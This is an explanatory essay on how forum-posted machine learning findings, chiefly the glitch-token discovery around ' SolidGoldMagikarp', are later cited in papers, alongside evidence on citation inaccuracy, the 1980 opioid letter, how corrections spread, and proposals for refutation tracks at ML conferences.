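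The best evidence on the cause comes from OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training. Both signs tracked those counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens. The top 2% of candidates included 175 of these, so testing only that 2% would have found about 92% of them. The OLMo results confirmed Rumbelow and Watkins's tentative suggestion that the anomalous tokens "may be" those with little involvement in training.

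" SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in either of the GPT-2 models Land and Bartolo tested. They think the training text for GPT-J and Phi-2 differed more than GPT-2's did from the text used to build the tokeniser. Their threshold is strict, and they acknowledge that a token can fail the test and still cause trouble, but it remains a poor example of a glitch token in GPT-2.

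### A broader definition and a much larger count

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, identified glitch tokens from models' behaviour instead of their embeddings. They asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and state its length. A token counted as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens in the models' three vocabularies, which total 182,517 tokens.

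Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five types: misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question and random characters. They also found that text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model than the one that produced the post's insults, answered a token made of question marks with the same insult that Rumbelow and Watkins had recorded. It spelled "oreAndOnline" as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D", exactly as in the post.

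The two models agree more closely than one might expect. One user reported in tweets three days before the post appeared, collected as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", text-davinci-002 turned it into "disperse", and older instruction-tuned models behaved completely differently. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how such outputs can be used to match a tuned model to its base model. The tester who reran janus's mode-collapse prompts had at first got that relationship wrong.

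The broad definition explains most of the difference from Land and Bartolo's counts. They confirmed 20 tokens in Llama 2 7B, while Li and colleagues found 1,070 shared by the 7B and 13B chat versions, which have the same 32,000-token vocabulary. Some of the failures Li and colleagues counted have little to do with rare tokens. GPT-4 declined to repeat a slur, which counts as a failed repetition, and GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy". Language models are also often bad at counting letters because they read tokens, not letters.

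Lastly, Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up between 2% and 3.4% of the text on average in three widely used datasets of instructions and conversations. They take this as a sign of how much the problem matters in practice. It also suggests that many of these tokens are fairly common, so under-training can't be the reason the models failed on them.

### Newer models and newer tokens

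A later reviewer of the LessWrong post thought developers had mostly or entirely removed the phenomenon from contemporary models. This is true of many of the original examples. According to an update at the top of the post, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after publication. The follow-up had predicted that GPT-4 would use the same 50,257 tokens, but OpenAI gave it a new vocabulary about twice that size.

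The new vocabularies brought new glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many under-trained tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary, such as "useRalative", a misspelling from somebody's code. GPT-4o had a different set, including some that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Some of their candidate tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 caused failures in that model, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a different tokeniser. Without the weights, they could test these models only by asking them to repeat strings, so the lack of failures in Claude 3 shows only that the Claude 2.1 candidates no longer applied.

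Forum users have also kept looking for glitch tokens. Posts that link to the original include one from January 2025 on anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1, and another from that September on what OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss reveals about its training data. Researchers have moved from finding the tokens to repairing them. *GlitchPatch* (2026), from October, proposes doing this without retraining the model, by changing how the tokeniser splits the text around them. Like the nonsense-string control, this would rely on the fact that a model can often handle an unfamiliar string when it is split into familiar pieces.

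### Credit for the discovery

The training programme's page for *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, by Rumbelow and Watkins, lists 18 citations and gives Rumbelow's surname as Cooper. How the post appears in later work depends a good deal on when that work was written.

Land and Bartolo cite both 2023 posts, and a third by Martin Fell, as previous work on identifying the tokens. They add that the field still lacked reliable methods tested on a wide range of models. They thus credit the posts with the discovery but do not rely on them for the general claim. They cite a 2024 paper by Geiping and colleagues for the term "glitch tokens", although Watkins was already using the term in the comments in February 2023.

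Li and colleagues write that "practitioners have previously reported glitch tokens", with a numbered reference but without naming anyone in the sentence. Their abstract says that they "introduce and systematically explore" the phenomenon. "Explore" is fair, but "introduce" overstates their contribution, since forum readers had been discussing these tokens for more than a year.

More recent accounts begin with the systematic studies. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) credits Li and colleagues' 2024 study, which introduced the detection tool GlitchHunter, with the first comprehensive investigation, then describes two later tools. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives a similar account. A reader of either passage would get better evidence than the forum posts contain, but wouldn't learn that the subject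 began on a forum.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also states without qualification that glitch tokens "arise from *under-representation*" in the training text. Land and Bartolo's OLMo results support this for tokens that meet their definition. But the paper introduces the subject through Li and colleagues, whose definition includes many tokens that are not rare. Its explanation of glitch tokens and its count of them therefore come from studies that define the term differently, though each is defensible in its original study.

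### A test anyone could run in a minute

The post received unusual attention, with 679 points on LessWrong, but that alone didn't establish the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky praised it in a comment that he began by saying he hadn't had a chance to do due diligence. The moderator who curated the post quoted that comment as the reason for choosing it.

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could check the finding because the post named its tokens and gave the exact wording of the request. In *solidgoldmagikarp and other words that cause buggy behavior with chatgpt*, a user of the discussion site Tildes tried " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got an answer about the verb "distribute". Some other tokens produced only a quotation mark. Readers also didn't have to judge whether an effect was large, because the model could repeat almost any string and a failure to do so was obvious.

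People with specialised knowledge could contribute without knowing any machine learning. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, a Reddit bot on the list, joined the discussion to explain what the bot had done. The Bitcoin developer behind " gmaxwell" also joined and offered a theory about why his name was listed.

The chatbot test was easy to run but short-lived, because OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT. Anyone can still repeat the measurements on GPT-2 and GPT-J, because the models' embeddings are public and Rumbelow and Watkins published the tokens' index numbers and distances from the centre. Much of what they reported about davinci-instruct-beta is now available only as transcripts and spreadsheets, and the title of a forum post from January 2024 already refers to the final days of open GPT-3 research.

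## How accurately papers repeat what they cite, and whether corrections reach them

Even reviewed journal articles often misquote each other. In medicine, about one citation in six misstates its source in some way. There seems to be no comparable figure for machine learning papers or for citations of forum posts, so it is unclear whether the loose citations in the six cases are worse than usual. Corrections to journal and conference papers also often fail to reach the papers that cite them, though for different reasons than corrections to forum posts.

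### How often citations go wrong

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 statements in medical texts against their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means that the source did not support the statement at all. In a typical minor error, a source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients and the citing paper referred to "42 patients". The 16.9% also includes statements that cited a review article for a finding that came from elsewhere. Error rates have not improved since the 1980s. They varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

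Estimates from other fields are similar. Cobb and colleagues checked 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals in 2024 and found that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* puts the figure at around a quarter for high-impact general science journals. These studies define errors differently, so their figures shouldn't be used to rank the fields.

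### Thirteen million citing sentences

Checking citations by hand is slow and requires expertise. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, automated it:

1. They started with about 42 million English-language papers and looked for sentences that ended with a single source in brackets. A classifier kept the sentences that gave background information.
2. Another classifier picked out the results and conclusions in each cited paper, which made up about 30% of its sentences.
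3. A language model trained on pairs of scientific statements scored how closely the citing sentence matched each of these, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims).
4. They kept the highest score, because authors rarely indicate which sentence they have in mind.

This gave 13 million sentence pairs, most scoring near 3.5. The bracket rule excludes sentences such as "Brandt (2023) found that...", so the study mostly covers the style authors use for unqualified citations.

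The score misses some of the changes that matter most. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples of an accurate citation, the original study reported that music and maternal speech during pregnancy were "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours. The citing paper turned this association into a possible means of prevention, saying that they "might prevent" autistic traits, yet the pair scored 4.147. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a miscitation, and this example suggests that a high score doesn't rule one out.

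Keeping the best match also favours papers that repeat a source's boldest sentence. If the method were applied to Gurnee's post on SAE errors, a paper that copied the claim in the title would probably score well even if it left out any doubts Gurnee expressed further down.

Scores were higher when the cited paper was recent, free to read, in the same field, or by one of the citing authors. Medium-sized teams did better than small or large ones. Scores fell as the first author's h-index rose (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each), but the last author's h-index made no clear difference. The data cover only citations of scholarly papers. Papers might cite forum posts fairly accurately, since the posts are free to read and the people who cite them often work on the same problems.

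Chen and colleagues also tested for a "telephone effect", in which a claim changes as authors repeat it from one another. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same year and field. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original paper, but one also cited an intermediate paper that had cited the original. The paper that also cited the intermediate one scored 0.06 lower on average. Papers also tended to score lower when the intermediate paper had cited the original inaccurately.

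That difference is small on a scale that spans four points. It may also have other causes, since authors who cite the intermediate paper might cite more papers and take less care over each. But the design probably misses the most worrying behaviour, which is taking a claim from an intermediate paper and citing only the original. Authors who do this would be in the comparison group, which would make the measured difference too small.

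There is some evidence that authors cite papers they have not read. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied how misprints spread through reference lists in physics, and estimated in 2005 that authors copy 70–90% of their references from other papers' lists. Some authors may have read the source and copied only the reference, so this is an upper limit on the share of references cited without being read.

### A five-sentence letter on addiction

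The best-known case of citations omitting a finding's original setting comes from medicine. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients "despite widespread use of narcotic drugs in hospitals" (quoted in *How a 101-word letter in an academic journal*, Becker's Hospital Review).

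*A 1980 letter on the risk of opioid addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) counted 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Of these, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe (Inverse), and 491 (81%) left out that the patients had been in hospital (The Washington Times, 2017). Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1995. One citing author wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction" (quoted by CBS News).

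Even accounts that blame the letter for the opioid crisis misreport it. Inverse summarises it as a claim about patients with chronic pain, but the letter doesn't mention chronic pain. Becker's Hospital Review gives the number of patients as 11,822 instead of 11,882. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of opioids and the brain, states that four patients had a well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", although Porter and Jick reported no follow-up after discharge. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery* limits the claim to hospital use in a few words, giving the result as 4 of 11,882 patients "after narcotic use in hospital", though it calls the letter a study.

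The 81% figure is weak evidence about citation in general, because Leung and colleagues chose this letter for its notorious influence. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of a single source from their analysis to avoid that kind of selection. Generalizing from the six forum results requires the same caution.

The letter does show that a respected journal's name is no protection. Most readers would not realise from the journal, year and page in a reference list that the source was a single paragraph.

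### How corrections travel

A citing paper usually doesn't change after publication, so when someone corrects its source, readers still see the old sentence and reference. They can find the correction only if they open the source, and even then, whether they see it depends on how it was made.

| Correction | What a reader finds on opening the source |
|---|---|
| Banner on a forum post | The correction, usually followed by the original text |
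| Unmarked edit to a forum post | The new text, which may no longer contain the claim |
| Comment on a forum post | The original claim, with the correction somewhere below it |
| New version of a preprint on arXiv | The latest version, unless the reference links to an older one |
| Erratum in a journal | The original article, with a link to a separate notice |

A banner, such as janus's correction about mode collapse, works best for readers who follow the link. An unmarked edit is more confusing, because the reader may conclude that the citing author invented the claim. A comment is easy to miss, especially on a long page. On arXiv, the page for an old version of a preprint lists the newer versions, but the old PDF does not. A journal's erratum is the most official kind of correction, but a PDF saved earlier won't include it.

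Journals can also be slow. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published an editor's note about the 1980 letter only in 2017, alongside the analysis by Leung and colleagues. In an editorial in another medical journal, Becker called the note unprecedented.

The large machine learning conferences mostly lack even this. According to *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), they have no editorial board that can remove a clearly flawed paper after acceptance, and no way to attach an erratum. One of them, ICLR, accepts public comments on its reviewing site, but few people see them. A well-known paper on representing documents as vectors has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results could not be reproduced. Readers can learn of the problem only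 by piecing together comments scattered across the internet.

A separately published critique may not help much either. One critique of a prominent paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes. This ratio overstates the problem somewhat, because some papers cite the original for reasons that don't require citing the critique.

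Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate was associated with an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years. The decline grew with time. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts citations to less than half in the following years, but that retracted papers still received about two citations a year. It describes the effect of a failed replication as much weaker, if there is one at all. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary, summarises a study of replication projects in psychology, economics and general science, which found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated.

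Citation counts are a crude measure of whether a correction reached later papers, because a paper that cites both the original post and its correction still adds to the original's count. Engels and colleagues did this when they cited Gurnee's SAE result and then the improved baseline, so their readers learned of both. A better study would count how many later papers mention the original and its correction together, but nobody seems to have done this for forum posts.

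### Whether forum results should support factual claims

Some researchers would keep informal sources out of a paper's factual claims. Schaeffer and colleagues give several reasons to distrust a critique of a paper if the critique appears only on blogs or social media: no independent expert has examined it, it may not stay online, and its author's following can matter more than the evidence. Relying on these sites also leaves out researchers who don't use them. Most of these objections apply equally to experiments. For example, dozens of conversations did not reveal janus's mistake about the training method.

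However, forums can expose results and errors quickly. Commenters on Gurnee's original post questioned the choice of noise about six months before Lee and Heimersheim published a test of it. Comments also led nostalgebraist to withdraw part of the logit lens claim. Because the comments are public, readers can judge an objection and see whether the author answered it. But a post with no objections may have had no careful readers.

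The other main defence of forum results is that reviewed papers also contain errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one mistake flagged as potentially substantive, meaning that it might change a result or mislead a typical reader. One paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100.

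Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263. They also planted 90 mistakes in five of their own papers, and the program found 60% of these, so it probably misses many real ones. But the people checking its output had also built it, and the program checked papers without rerunning any experiments. The study therefore shows that review lets errors through, but not how many findings would fail to replicate. Paper length may also explain part of the difference between venues.

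For failures of the findings themselves, Schaeffer and colleagues point to a 2021 study that re-examined more than 16 prominent publications in deep reinforcement learning. It concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. They also describe an error that spread through reviewed papers much as a forum claim might. In 2020, OpenAI researchers gave a formula for how far best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-rated of n outputs, moves a model from its original distribution:

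KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula log n − (n−1)/n, for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, is only an upper limit, though it was presented as exact. Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, and the reward model scores one higher. The best of 16 samples will almost always be the higher-scoring reply, so the true KL divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives about 1.84. Several later papers relied on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the correct value would change those papers' results.

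These examples are also biased, because Schaeffer and colleagues took part in several of the disputes they describe. They admit that each story probably has another side. They also rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques after publication.

Nobody appears to have run the same checks on a sample of forum posts, so it's unclear which kind of source is more reliable. The evidence does weaken the argument for a blanket rule. A ban on citing forum results would have excluded the original evidence for glitch tokens, which held up, while permitting the incorrect formula. It makes more sense to base the standard on how much of a paper's argument depends on the claim. If the main conclusion depends on it, the authors should repeat the experiment or cite someone who has. If the claim is only background, an accurate description of the original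 experiment is probably enough.

### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want the large machine learning conferences to review and publish critiques of earlier papers in a separate track. A submission could challenge a paper's assumptions or interpretation even if the paper's experiments are reproducible. It would have to address a central claim, provide evidence that others can check, and improve on the original in some way instead of only attacking it. The criticised paper's authors would have a role in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original, as journals do with errata.

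They answer three objections. The first is that conferences already accept important refutations, such as the 2021 study of reinforcement learning, which won an award. They reply that reviewers often don't care about the paper being criticised, or have ties to it. The second is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope strict standards would prevent. The third is that a refutation can also be wrong. They mention a paper claiming that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

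Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS has since made two changes in the same direction, although neither announcement mentions the proposal:

- In April, NeurIPS (2026) let authors label a main-track submission "Negative Results" if its main contribution is "understanding a negative result". The bar for significance and originality is high, and one of its examples is a 2016 paper that overturned a common belief about why neural networks generalise.
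- NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, will be an official track at the December 2026 conference. It treats a careful failure to reproduce a result as being as valuable as a confirmation. TMLR has to accept each paper before the track will consider it.

These changes are less than Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the new track as an experiment, and its papers will not be part of the NeurIPS proceedings. Neither change guarantees a link from the original paper to its refutation, which was the part of the proposal most likely to help later readers.

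The reproducibility track also covers claims that leading machine learning conferences and journals have published since 2025. A replication of janus's 2022 post would not qualify by itself, but someone could test a forum result there if a recent conference paper had repeated it as its own claim.

### What a careful citation contains

Authors can cite forum results carefully without waiting for conferences to change. They can give the model and setting, say whether the poster called the result preliminary, include the date they read the post, and mention the latest test of the claim, if there is one.

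Because posts can change, the date lets a later reader look for an archived copy to compare with the current text. For a preprint, the version number is more useful for this than the date. The latest test takes the most work to find, since it may be in a comment, a later post or a paper that uses different terms. It makes sense to search the post's comments and the pages that link to it first, then the papers that cite it. The citing author should read the test as critically as the original, because the test may be just as small, like the one that used ten greentext completions to check janus's result.

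Brandt's invented experiment on spelling mistakes can serve as an example again. The unqualified version was:

"Language models answer more briefly when a question contains spelling mistakes (Brandt, 2023)."

Suppose another invented researcher, Osei, later repeated the experiment on four larger models. A careful version would be:

In a forum post that describes the result as preliminary, Brandt (2023, accessed 3 March 2026) found that one small model answered twenty questions more briefly when they contained spelling mistakes. Osei (2025) repeated the test on four larger models and found the effect in only one.

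This is about four times as long, and conference papers have page limits. An author short of space can put the access date in the reference list and shorten the rest: "One small model answered misspelled questions more briefly in a preliminary test (Brandt, 2023), but three of four larger models did not (Osei, 2025)." An author who has searched for later tests and found none can add the four words "we found no replication."
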